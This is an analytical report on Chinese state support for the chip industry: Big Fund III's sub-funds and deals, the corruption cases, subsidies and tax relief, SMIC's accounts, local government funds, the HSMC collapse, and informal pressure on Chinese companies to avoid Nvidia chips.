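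Phase I spread its money across the industry. TrendForce counts 75 projects, including investments in the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu, the toolmaker Naura, the design software company Empyrean and the memory maker YMTC. GF Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated that at least 60% of phase I's early investment went into chip manufacturing.

Sources disagree about where phase II invested. A Taiwanese financial site cited by TrendForce reported that phase II put more emphasis on strengthening the supply chain as US restrictions grew. Huanqiu quotes the broker Huaxin Securities as saying that the first two phases invested mainly in equipment and materials. But CSC Financial estimated that 75% of phase II's investment went into factories, an even larger share than in phase I.

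The biggest known deals support CSC Financial's estimate. In 2020 phase II put $1.5 billion, or about 10.7 billion yuan, into an SMIC plant in Shanghai. It made two larger investments in memory makers in 2023, putting about 13 billion yuan into YMTC and then 14.56 billion into Changxin Xinqiao, a CXMT affiliate, for 33.15% of the affiliate's registered capital. TrendForce, citing the same Taiwanese site, nevertheless calls the SMIC deal phase II's largest single investment.

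The YMTC deal is some of the better evidence that US controls influenced the fund's choices. The United States put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, cutting it off from American tools, and the fund's second phase invested in the company early the next year. However, the fund had backed YMTC since its first phase, and a memory factory needs new capital every few years with or without sanctions.

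### Where the 344 billion yuan has gone

Big Fund III invests largely through sub-funds, which are partnerships where the limited partner supplies nearly all the money and the general partner chooses the investments. According to business registrations from around the end of 2024, Huaxin Dingxin has capital of 93.093 billion yuan and Guotou Jixin has 71.071 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund followed in January 2025 with 60.06 billion. Big Fund III committed 93 billion, 71 billion and 60 billion of these totals, so the managing side contributes only about 0.1% of each.

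| Sub-fund | From Big Fund III, billion yuan | Field | Deals TrendForce lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huaxin Dingxin | 93 | Advanced packaging and reusable chip designs | Tiansui Xinyuan (300 million yuan), Anhui Juhe (price not given) |
| Guotou Jixin | 71 | Equipment and materials | Tuojing Jianke (450 million yuan) |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 | AI computing, models, data and applications | YunSilicon, TsingMicro and Beijing Aijieko Xin (prices not given) |
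| Remainder | 120 | Not assigned to these three | – |

The three sub-funds account for 224 billion yuan, or 65% of the fund's 344 billion. Much less is known to have reached companies. The deal prices in TrendForce's August 2026 account total 750 million yuan, about 0.2% of the fund. Actual spending must be higher, because four of the six deals have no published price and TrendForce names only one flagship deal in equipment and materials, which it describes as phase III's most active area. But even 20 times the disclosed amount would be less than 5% of the fund.

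The Tuojing Jianke deal shows most clearly what phase III is meant to do. The company is a spin-off from Tuojing Technology, which makes machines that deposit thin films on wafers. It develops equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips that could make HBM denser. Most HBM makers connect the stacked memory chips with tiny bumps of solder. In hybrid bonding, manufacturers polish two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, line up their copper contacts to within a fraction of a micrometre and press them together. The insulating material around the copper sticks first, and heating then makes the copper expand and fuse. Without solder between the chips, the stack can be thinner and have many more connections.

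China is weak in HBM and cannot freely import it, so the investment fits the argument that phase III targets bottlenecks, the steps where foreign suppliers can stop Chinese production. The investment's size is a poor measure of its priority, because the engineers and test equipment a tool developer needs cost less than the hundreds of finished machines a factory needs. Phase II's investment in SMIC was about 24 times as large and paid for only part of one plant.

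Huaxin Dingxin's investments fit this argument less well. It bought 31.58% of Tiansui Xinyuan for 300 million yuan. Tiansui Xinyuan's main assets are designs for processing camera images in cars and for controlling displays, which came from a company controlled by VeriSilicon, a Chinese chip design firm. Cars are far from the main target of US controls. The other disclosed investment, an 18% stake in Anhui Juhe, is closer to the stated purpose. Anhui Juhe makes packaging for chiplets, small chips that a manufacturer combines into a larger processor. Chiplets are especially useful to companies without EUV machines, because small chips are easier to make without defects than one large chip.

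The fund's AI chip investments cover several technical approaches, which TrendForce says is a way to spread risk. This is closer to venture capital than to a state program that picks one design and orders it in bulk. YunSilicon makes chips that connect processors in a cluster, and Beijing Aijieko Xin develops general-purpose accelerators. TsingMicro works on chips that calculate inside the memory, which reduces the time and energy spent moving data. That could be valuable where HBM is scarce, although such chips have yet to replace conventional accelerators for training large models.

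### The AI fund and DeepSeek

The National AI Industry Investment Fund extends phase III's investments beyond chips. Zhang Jianhua of MIIT, the industry ministry, presented it in April 2025 as a source of "national-level patient capital" with a 13-year horizon, according to *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025). It can invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and Zhang singled out embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

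If all 60 billion yuan went to software and robots, phase III would have 284 billion yuan left for chips, which is 39% more than phase II had, rather than 69% more. The actual reduction will be smaller because the AI fund can also invest in chip companies. zhangxinyue reports that Big Fund III "injected the full 60 billion", but The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running* calls the sum registered capital, so it may well be a commitment that Big Fund III will pay over several years.

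The AI fund was approved on 17 January 2025, days after Washington tightened chip controls and blacklisted more than two dozen Chinese companies, according to a South China Morning Post report in The Star. The timing is weak evidence that the fund was a response to those measures, because a fund of this size takes months to set up and its main investor had existed since the previous May.

DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time in June 2026. It collected more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Whether the AI fund took part is unconfirmed. The Information, an American technology publication, lists its reports on the round under the fund's name, which suggests a connection but not necessarily an investment. Its article *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that a later round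 of nearly $16 billion included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The AI fund is plausibly one of them.

A stake in DeepSeek would have been expensive for the AI fund. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports a July disclosure by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. That values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan, so a 1% stake would cost the AI fund 3.5 billion yuan, or nearly 6% of its capital, which is hard to reconcile with its stated aim to "invest early, invest small". DeepSeek was also attracting plenty of other money, and its founder had said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to chips. State shareholders could give Beijing more influence over DeepSeek, but their money would do little to fix its chip shortage unless it came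 with computing power.

### The corruption cases

Investigators began looking into the Big Fund in the summer of 2022, before the broad US controls of that October. The South China Morning Post's *China’s state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal* reported that at least three senior executives were under investigation. They included the fund's president, Ding Wenwu, whom the authorities suspected of "serious violations of discipline and laws", a phrase that usually means corruption. The fund made almost no investments for several months. In March 2023 Zhang Xin, an official from MIIT, became its head, according to Caixin's *China’s Scandal-Plagued Semiconductor ‘Big Fund’ Gets New Chief* (2023).

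More is public about Lu Jun, who until late 2020 ran Sino IC Capital, which managed the fund's money. The Communist Party expelled Lu for embezzlement and taking bribes after a six-month investigation, Cao reported in the South China Morning Post. Party investigators said Lu acquired and fitted out company real estate for private use, and took gifts that might have swayed official decisions. These are party findings, not court verdicts, and according to China Policy, Lu and Ding were both still awaiting trial in early 2026, more than three and a half years after the investigations began.

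Zhao Weiguo, a prominent businessman caught up in the same crackdown, was chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that received money from the Big Fund and was the parent of YMTC. In May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave him a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which becomes life imprisonment if he commits no further crimes in that time. Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025) reports that he embezzled state assets worth more than 470 million yuan. The court also fined him 12 million yuan for illegally enriching family and friends and harming a listed company, according to The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence*.

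The 470 million yuan is small beside Unigroup's business losses. The company's assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, largely on borrowed money, before it defaulted on its bonds and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2021. Most of the losses came from debt and ambitious acquisitions, which a state investor could have questioned even if every executive had been honest. However, YMTC survived its parent's collapse and became one of China's most important chipmakers, so not all the money behind Unigroup's projects was wasted.

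The scandal may have shaped phase III as much as the US controls did. Investors quoted in China Policy's summary expect the new phase to be more cautious because of the crackdown. Sino IC Capital also controls less of the money than before. It manages Huaxin Dingxin, but an arm of the State Development and Investment Corporation runs Guotou Jixin, and Guozhi Investment, a state-backed company in Shanghai, manages the AI fund. Splitting the money among three managers limits how much any one of them can steal or invest badly, but it also makes the money harder to direct centrally. Greater caution could explain why so few investments have appeared.

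### Selling the older holdings

Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reports that the Big Fund announced a series of share sales in early 2026, as its older phases reached the stage of collecting returns. It planned to sell up to 2% of Anlogic, of which it held 5.73%, and up to 3% of a Shanghai silicon wafer maker, of which it held 15.49%. It also cut its stake in Suzhou Centec from 14.6% to 14%, and in Telink from 6.93% to 5.97%.

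These sales seem too small to support China Policy's view that they signal "decade-long subsidies are ending" and companies must stand alone, especially while phase III has most of its money left to invest. A fund with a limited life has to sell at some point. Chinese stock exchange rules also normally keep a large shareholder from selling more than 3% of a company in any 90 days, so we should expect gradual exits.

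The investors in the same summary say the fund is leaving mature parts of the market to concentrate on bottlenecks, but Anlogic does not fit that explanation well. It designs programmable chips, a field that American companies dominate and in which China still needs a domestic supplier. Anlogic lost between 230 million and 280 million yuan in 2025, and its revenue fell by 15% to 22%, so the fund may be reducing its stake because the investment has performed poorly.

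CXMT and YMTC matter far more for the fund's returns. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that both were turning to the capital markets. Phase II directly held about 8.73% of CXMT, while phases I and II held 11.97% and 11.38% of YMTC. Stakes in unlisted companies are hard to value and sell. A listing gives them a daily market price and lets the fund sell shares once the lock-up period for existing investors ends.

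For every 100 billion yuan of market value, the CXMT stake would be worth 8.7 billion yuan and the combined YMTC stakes 23.4 billion, before accounting for any new shares the companies issue. If phase II spent only the roughly 13 billion yuan it invested in 2023 on YMTC, it would break even at a company value of about 114 billion yuan, ignoring inflation and the return it could have earned elsewhere. The cost of the CXMT holding is harder to work out because phase II also put money into Changxin Xinqiao.

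A high listing price would be an incomplete measure of success. The fund could not sell large stakes quickly without pushing down the price, and investors may value these companies highly because they expect the state to keep supporting them. In *National Industrial Investment Fund and Enterprise Value*, Luo, Song and Xie compared how chip companies' value changed after the Big Fund invested with how it changed at companies the fund had not yet backed or never backed. They found that the fund's investment significantly raised a company's value by making finance easier to obtain and lifting market confidence. Their method accounts for lasting differences between companies, but the fund may have picked those that were about to grow anyway. A higher value also does not show that a company can replace a foreign supplier.

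### More money or different targets

Whether phase III raises annual investment depends on how quickly it spends. Huanqiu reports that phase I finished investing in May 2018, less than four years after it began, at an average of about 38 billion yuan a year. Phase II started in late 2019 and was still investing in early 2026, so its average was below 34 billion. Phase III would average 69 billion a year if it invested everything within five years, but only 34 billion if it took ten, the period in which the banks expect to pay. At the slower rate, annual spending would be roughly the same as before despite the fund's record size, except in years when phases II and III overlap.

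The evidence for a change in targets is stronger, though the change is less complete than TrendForce suggests. HBM bonding equipment, chiplet packaging and AI accelerators are all close to what Washington restricted, and none of the phase III deals TrendForce describes is for a factory. But phase I had already invested in toolmakers and design software, and the priorities of 2024 also reflect the AI boom. TrendForce says phase III has moved away from mature-node factories, so the fund could still invest in advanced ones.

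If most of the 120 billion yuan outside the three sub-funds goes to SMIC or the memory makers, phase III will look much more like its predecessors. Regular figures for the capital shareholders have paid in and the money the sub-funds have passed on to companies would show whether the fund is spending faster than before.

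## Subsidies, tax relief and local government money

Besides investing through Big Fund III, the Chinese state supports chip companies with grants, tax relief, cheap loans and money from cities and provinces. Researchers disagree about the total. For the foundry SMIC alone, estimates range from about 9% of revenue to more than 40%, depending on the years covered and on whether state investment in its factories counts as a subsidy.

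Total state support helps show whether US restrictions changed Chinese policy. Big Fund III appears to have invested slowly, but that would matter much less if support through the other channels had risen sharply after October 2022.

### How the money reaches companies

| Channel | Who bears the cost | Where an outsider can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grants | Central, provincial and city budgets | Company accounts, often as a single sum |
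| Tax holidays and research deductions | Central and local treasuries, which share income tax | Tax notes in company accounts |
| Cheap loans | State banks and their savers | Only by comparison with a commercial rate |
| Cheap land | City governments | Rarely |
| Local equity funds | Local state companies and their lenders | Shareholder registers |
| Computing vouchers | City budgets | City announcements |
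| Electricity discounts | Provinces, grid companies or other customers | Mostly press reports |

Income-tax relief depends on the process node. Under rules that the State Council issued in August 2020, a factory making chips at 28 nanometres or below pays no income tax for ten years, provided it will operate for more than 15. At 65 nanometres or below, it pays nothing for five years, then half the standard 25% rate for another five. At 130 nanometres or below, it pays nothing for two years, then half the standard rate for three. The five-year exemption already existed in 2018, but the ten-year one was new. It came three months after Washington moved to cut off Huawei's chip supply.

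A new factory's tax holiday starts when it first earns revenue. Chip factories often lose money for years because their machines depreciate quickly, so part of the holiday can run out before there is any profit to tax.

Companies in China can generally deduct 200 yuan from their taxable income for every 100 yuan they spend on research. From 2023 to 2027, chip companies can deduct 220 yuan. At a 25% tax rate, deducting 120 yuan more than it spent saves a chip company 30 yuan in tax, but a company in a full tax holiday saves nothing.

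Cheap loans are harder to measure. State banks issue most corporate loans in China at rates close to the country's one-year benchmark, according to the OECD, which keeps a database of industrial subsidies. A risky chipmaker would normally pay a higher rate, and the difference is the subsidy. Cities provide a similar subsidy when they lease land to companies for less than other tenants would pay, hoping to recover the money through jobs and taxes.

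Computing vouchers pay part of an AI company's bill for rented computing power, so they help the customer instead of the manufacturer. In late 2024, Shenzhen offered up to 500 million yuan in vouchers a year.

The electricity discounts are more closely tied to self-reliance. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut power bills by up to half, but only for large data centers that run on Chinese chips, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Technology companies had complained to regulators about the cost of using Huawei and Cambricon chips, most of which are less energy efficient than Nvidia's.

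Tom's Hardware puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour and mentions cash incentives large enough to run a data center for about a year. If 0.4 yuan is half the normal price, a center drawing 100 megawatts all year would save about 350 million yuan. However, Tom's Hardware and Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) both rely on a single Financial Times report, which cited unnamed sources. Semafor notes that the companies' costs rose after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, so the provinces were partly covering costs that Beijing had caused.

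### What SMIC's accounts reveal

SMIC recorded $473 million of government funding in 2025 and had revenue of $9,327 million, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The report's list of one-off gains includes only $223 million of that funding. Tax holidays and reduced rates saved the company another $220 million, and an "additional deduction", presumably the one for research, saved $121 million.

These total $813 million, or 8.7% of revenue. Without this support, most of SMIC's $989 million profit for the year would have disappeared.

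That sum leaves out some support. Under SMIC's accounting rules, a grant for machinery can be deducted from the machinery's recorded cost, in which case the grant appears only as lower depreciation. The sum also excludes any benefit from below-market loans, because the accounts don't show what SMIC would pay at commercial rates. SMIC owed lenders about $11.8 billion on average and recorded $216 million of interest, a rate of 1.8%. Its actual rate is probably higher, because it adds some interest to the cost of factories under construction. Each percentage point below a commercial rate would save SMIC about $118 million a year.

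State investment in the factories may be worth more than the grants. SMIC owns only 40% of SMSC, the Shanghai subsidiary that makes its most advanced chips. SMSC has registered capital of $10.1 billion. The annual report does not name the other owners, but they include the Big Fund and Shanghai's chip fund. In 2020, Big Fund II invested $1.5 billion in SMSC, and the city's second fund invested $750 million.

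Outside shareholders held $13.6 billion of the equity in SMSC and four similar SMIC subsidiaries at the end of 2025. Their share of the year's profit was $303 million, a return of about 2.4% on their average stake, and they received no dividends. If private investors would have wanted an 8% return, the shortfall was about $690 million. Counting that shortfall as a subsidy would raise SMIC's total subsidies to 16% of revenue.

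That result depends heavily on the choice of 8%, and the state investors may still do well. At the end of 2025, SMIC agreed to buy out the other owners of SMNC, a Beijing subsidiary, with new shares worth about 40.6 billion yuan, more than twice their 49% share of SMNC's registered capital.

The accounts also suggest that grants and shareholders willing to wait for returns keep new factories going, while tax relief helps mainly those that later become profitable. SMIC had $3.8 billion of past tax losses that it did not expect to use, mostly because some subsidiaries have never made steady profits. Tax relief is worth little to those subsidiaries.

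### Shanghai's funds

Shanghai set up its first chip fund in 2016 and a second phase in 2020, each with registered capital of 24 billion yuan. The third phase has 6 billion yuan after an increase of 5.5 billion, according to DQIndia's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*. The funds have backed more than 20 companies, including SMIC, the foundry HLMC and ACM Research Shanghai, which makes wafer-cleaning machines. The two larger phases came before the broad US controls of October 2022, so the fund's capital has not surged since the controls, although the third phase may still grow.

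The city now also invests through three funds of funds, for chips, biomedicine and AI, which put money into smaller funds that then choose the companies. In January 2026 they selected 17 of these smaller funds and planned to invest 4.71 billion yuan in them, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Four of the 17 are for chips and are to receive 1.4 billion yuan. Their managers have identified 41 possible projects in the city, from memory and AI chips to advanced packaging.

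The three funds of funds have invested about 41 billion yuan so far, and the city says this attracted nearly 200 billion yuan of "social capital". Chinese officials use this term for money from outside the government budget, which can come from state-owned companies.

Adding up such figures counts some money twice. Of the third chip fund's 6 billion yuan, 4.5 billion came from another Shanghai state fund, apparently the city's fund of funds for chips. Another 500 million came from a firm backed by Pudong district. A Shanghai state company also owns part of Big Fund III.

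Insurance companies are a newer source of funding. Li (2026), in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*, reports that China Life planned to provide 4.999 billion yuan of a new 5 billion yuan chip fund. If the investments fail, the insurer and possibly its policyholders bear the loss, which does not appear in any government budget.

In August 2026 Shanghai published a five-year plan that puts chips, biopharmaceuticals and AI at the center of its industrial policy. *Shanghai's 15th Five-Year Plan bets on chips, AI, advanced packaging* (Fan, 2026) describes a shift in focus from expansion to higher-value fields such as advanced chips, packaging and critical materials. Shanghai has the companies and engineers to attempt this, but many other cities have chosen some of the same industries with far fewer of both.

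### Why cities duplicate projects, and how HSMC failed

A city leader who attracts a chip factory can point to investment and jobs within a few years, while the losses come later, often under a successor, and fall partly on state banks. Local governments also keep 40% of corporate income tax and half of value-added tax, so a factory in the next province brings them no tax revenue. Many local funds have required companies to invest a multiple of what the fund put in, in the same city, so a company that raised money in three cities might open three sites.

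The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC. A little-known private company and the government of Wuhan's Dongxihu district founded it in November 2017. The district paid in its 200 million yuan, but the private company never paid the 1.8 billion yuan it owed for its planned 90% stake.

HSMC planned to invest 128 billion yuan and make 14-nanometre chips, then 7-nanometre ones, although its founders had never run a chip factory. Construction began in 2018. In 2019 the company hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, which made the project far more credible to engineers and suppliers.

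HSMC was already running short of money. In November 2019 a court froze some of its land after a subcontractor sued over unpaid bills. The next month HSMC held a ceremony for the arrival of an ASML lithography machine, and in January 2020 it pledged the machine, still unused, to a local bank for a loan of about 580 million yuan.

In July 2020 the district government warned that the project had a large funding gap and might stop at any time. The district put HSMC's spending at 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019. Chiang left that summer, and the district took over the company in November. In February 2021 HSMC, which never produced a chip, told its remaining staff to leave.

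US controls had little to do with this, since ASML delivered the machine. The district put public money and land into a company whose majority owner had paid nothing, a fact the district could have checked at any point.

HSMC was not the only large chip project to stall. The state-run magazine *Outlook* counted six projects of more than 10 billion yuan each that stalled in five provinces in little over a year. Fujian Jinhua, a memory chip maker, did fail because it lost access to US technology. The United States put it on the Entity List in October 2018, and the foreign engineers installing its equipment went home.

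Beijing responded in October 2020, when the NDRC, China's planning agency, blamed companies with no experience, technology or talent and warned that officials who backed their projects would be held responsible for the losses. It also tightened its control over approvals for large chip factories. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments to stop creating investment funds to lure companies, and encouraged them to drop requirements that the funds invest locally.

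These changes seem to have helped prevent the crudest failures. No chip factory project is known to have collapsed on HSMC's scale since, and most of the large projects have gone to experienced companies such as SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. But the changes did not stop local governments from duplicating one another's projects, and some of the resulting data centers are idle. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

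### Two packages that Beijing has not announced

Two much-quoted figures for Chinese chip subsidies come from press reports of planned support. The first is from December 2022, two months after the broad US controls, when Reuters reported that Beijing was preparing more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) of support over five years, mainly subsidies and tax credits. Reuters cited three unnamed sources, and The Business Standard carried the report as *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms*. Most of the money would go towards refunding Chinese companies 20% of the price of domestic chipmaking equipment. Two of the sources expected the plan to start as early as the first quarter of 2023.

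These details don't fit together. If more than 500 billion yuan went to 20% refunds, companies would have to buy more than 2.5 trillion yuan of Chinese equipment in five years, or over $70 billion a year. China bought about $50 billion of chipmaking equipment from all countries in 2024, a record year.

Beijing never announced the trillion-yuan package. In January 2023 Bloomberg reported that officials were considering a pause in costly chip subsidies because the pandemic had strained the budget. Later that year the government enacted two tax measures, the larger research deduction and an extra value-added tax credit for chip companies. Big Fund III followed in 2024, but it does not refund purchases. Part of the package may have survived in these measures, but the trillion-yuan figure refers to planned rather than actual spending.

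The second report came from Bloomberg on 12 December 2025, according to Trivium China's *China reportedly considering tremendously large chip support package* (2025). Officials were considering 200 to 500 billion yuan of subsidies and other financial support. The top of that range is well above Big Fund III's 344 billion yuan. Asianet Newsable says the money would be separate from the fund, and that officials were still debating the amount and the recipients. No published budget or regulation is known to match the reported package.

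The first report suggests that officials were discussing a huge response within weeks of the October rules, which fits the view that denying China technology spurred Beijing to act. The measures they enacted were much smaller, and budget pressure seems to have been an important reason, whereas officials running a true crash program would have worried less about cost.

### The domestic-equipment rule

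Chinese toolmakers did get more orders, but through a requirement on their customers. Chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must show in their purchasing tenders that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). Beijing has not published the rule, and Reuters relies on three unnamed people. They said officials usually reject applications below the threshold but allow exceptions when supplies are short and relax the rule for advanced production lines, and one said the eventual aim is 100% Chinese equipment.

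The requirement costs the government almost nothing directly. The chipmaker and its shareholders, many of which are state funds, bear the cost of lower output while the company gets an unfamiliar machine to work.

A former employee of the toolmaker Naura told Reuters that Chinese factories did not give local toolmakers much of a chance until the US restrictions forced them to. This is direct evidence that losing access to foreign tools pushed factories towards Chinese ones. The 50% rule also leads companies to choose Chinese tools where they could still buy American, Japanese or European ones. Naura is now testing its etching machines on SMIC's 7-nanometre line, and one of Reuters' sources credits the rule with speeding up Naura's progress.

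Lithography is a weaker case. Reuters counted a record 421 orders by state-linked bodies for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. The orders averaged only about 2 million yuan, so most must have been for parts or simple machines.

Chinese suppliers received about 23% of what Chinese chipmakers spent on new equipment in 2025, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, which uses data from the Chinese analysis firm ijiwei. Measured by the number of machines installed, their share was 35%, up from 25% a year earlier. The article describes this as the share of equipment already in the factories, but it may cover only machines installed during the year. Most of the equipment in the factories is years old, so a ten-point rise in one year seems too fast.

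The 23% and 35% figures differ because Chinese companies sell mostly cheaper machines, for etching, deposition and supporting steps, while lithography remains largely foreign. It is also unclear whether the 50% rule applies to the number of machines or the money spent on them. A worldwide equipment shortage has reportedly pushed Chinese buyers towards local suppliers too, so the rule and the US controls do not fully explain the shift.

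The share of Chinese equipment may rise quickly in new plants. The memory maker YMTC plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, well above the share at its existing factories (Wang, 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*). YMTC has been on the Entity List since 2022, so it has more reason than most chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment.

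### How much support in total

The OECD's June 2026 figures allow the widest comparison of government support between countries. The OECD uses the accounts of the largest companies in 15 industries to add up grants, income-tax relief and the value of below-market loans. Support for chip companies worldwide equalled just over 2% of their revenue between 2005 and 2024, but for those based in China it reached nearly 10% in 2021 and 2022.

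Support was therefore high before the October 2022 controls could have had much effect, but this was after the measures against Huawei and SMIC. Governments elsewhere were also spending more. According to an OECD brief, chip subsidies have risen relative to revenue in most regions since 2020 but remain larger in China.

An older OECD study, covering 2014 to 2018, also counted equity that governments supplied on better terms than a private investor would. It estimated that 21 large chip companies worldwide received more than $50 billion in total support. Chinese companies received 86% of the below-market equity, and SMIC received support worth over 40% of its revenue, as TechNode (2019) reported.

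| Estimate | Years | What it counts | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's accounts | 2025 | Grants and tax relief | 8.7% |
| SMIC, with outside investors' shortfall at 8% | 2025 | Grants, tax relief and equity | 16% |
| OECD, companies based in China | 2021 and 2022 | Grants, tax relief and loans | Nearly 10% |
| OECD, SMIC | 2014–18 | Grants, tax relief, loans and equity | Over 40% |

Much of the difference comes from equity, which the newer OECD database leaves out for now. SMIC was also much smaller in the earlier period, so the same amount of investment was a larger share of its revenue.

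Beijing rejected the 2026 report as one-sided, according to the South China Morning Post. Zhu and Guo, researchers at the Beijing think tank CF40, argue in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* that the OECD's focus on subsidies is outdated. They examined more than 5,300 listed companies and concluded that newer industries increasingly rely on their own cash flow, profits and share sales rather than cheap credit.

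The two sides disagree less about chips than they seem to, because the OECD itself finds that cheap loans are not very large in technology industries. But some investors buying chip companies' shares are state funds, so companies can also receive state support by selling shares.

Shanghai's chip industry had revenue of more than 480 billion yuan in 2025. If support equaled 10% of revenue, the OECD's figure, it would come to roughly 48 billion yuan a year. Big Fund III would invest 34 to 69 billion yuan a year nationwide, depending on its pace. The Shanghai estimate is probably too high because the city's revenue total includes foreign companies, but even half of it would be large compared with the national fund's yearly investment.

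Better figures may be hard to get. According to the OECD, many Chinese companies that used to list their government grants individually now publish a single total under "other income". SMIC does this, so outsiders cannot tell which government paid or what for. Estimates based on company accounts also miss projects like HSMC, which spent billions of yuan and never had any revenue to compare that spending with.

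## Official pressure to buy domestic chips instead of Nvidia's

Subsidies make Chinese chips cheaper, but a company whose software runs on Nvidia chips may still not want to switch. Since at least 2024, Chinese officials have also pressed companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, including ones that Washington was willing to let them buy.

People disagree about which government is closing the Chinese market to Nvidia, but US restrictions cannot be the only reason Chinese companies buy from Huawei. Washington was licensing the H200 for much of 2026, and Beijing let very few of the chips into the mainland. Jensen Huang says US restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's data center AI chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

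Officials have published almost none of their instructions, so most of the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

### How officials stop a purchase

Officials usually apply this pressure through window guidance, an informal instruction they give a company by telephone or in a meeting. It has no legal force of its own, but companies tend to obey because the ministries that issue it also decide on their licences, data centers and subsidies. In January 2026, for example, officials called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy Nvidia's H200 chips unless necessary, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*.

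On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publicly summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor" that would let someone track the chip or switch it off remotely. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips but published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed. The summons did not ban the H20, but it showed potential buyers that the regulator considered the chip suspect, and few managers would want to defend such a purchase later.

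Officials can also require approval for each purchase. To buy the H200, companies apply to the NDRC, China's planning agency, which decides case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Unlike a simple ban, this lets the NDRC ration the chips by company and purpose.

Customs officers enforce these decisions at the border. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that they had stepped up inspections of Nvidia chips at major ports. In January 2026, the customs authorities told customs brokers that the H200 could not enter. Hong Kong has its own customs territory, so chips can arrive and stay there without crossing the mainland border.

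The broadest measure is a reported ban on foreign AI chips in new data center projects that receive any state funding. Two unnamed people described the ban to Reuters in November 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Operators usually install chips late in construction, so the order probably led to many more cancelled purchases than removed chips.

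It is unclear whether the ban applied nationwide or how much of the market it covered. The two people did not name the regulators. By Reuters' count, AI data center projects have received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. Most Chinese data centers have received some, so a nationwide ban could reach well beyond government computing. One of the suspended projects, in a northwestern province, belonged to a private company that had planned to use Nvidia chips.

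Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force with no end date. However, the entry dates from the day of the Reuters report, so it does not show whether officials still enforce the ban.

### Why the orders stay unpublished

Chinese officials have not explained why they avoid written rules, but one advantage is that they can change course without having to withdraw or amend a published ban. In mid-January 2026, one of Reuters' sources called the instructions on the H200 "basically a ban for now". Later that month, Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s.

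Secrecy may also help Beijing negotiate, because it can offer to relax an unofficial restriction without first having to defend it. In January, it was unclear whether Beijing wanted to keep the H200 out for good, was still deciding, or was using the restrictions to bargain with Washington.

A published ban would be easier to challenge under World Trade Organization rules, which generally forbid import bans and quotas but make an exception for national security. China filed a WTO complaint against the US chip controls in December 2022. In May 2023, China's internet regulator openly barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron, and Washington protested at once. Unpublished orders attract fewer challenges and protests. In July 2026, while Beijing was rationing the H200, a Chinese embassy spokesperson could still say that China opposed the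 "politicisation" of technology, as The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports.

This flexibility makes planning harder for Chinese companies. A large data center takes a year or more to plan, and a company that does not know which chips it may import next spring cannot settle the center's design, power supply or software. Cautious companies will tend to choose Chinese chips even where officials would have allowed Nvidia's, so an unpublished order can have more effect than officials intended.

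### The moves against the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D

Beijing's pressure began before April 2025, when Washington started requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and recommending chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Early in 2025 the Financial Times reported that the NDRC was urging data centers to follow energy-efficiency rules that the H20 did not meet. But companies kept buying the chip in large numbers, so the early guidance was fairly weak.

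This is good evidence that Beijing was pushing Nvidia out on its own initiative, but we can infer little from it about what Beijing would have done without any US controls. Officials were discouraging purchases of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened to comply with those controls and whose supply Washington could cut off at any time.

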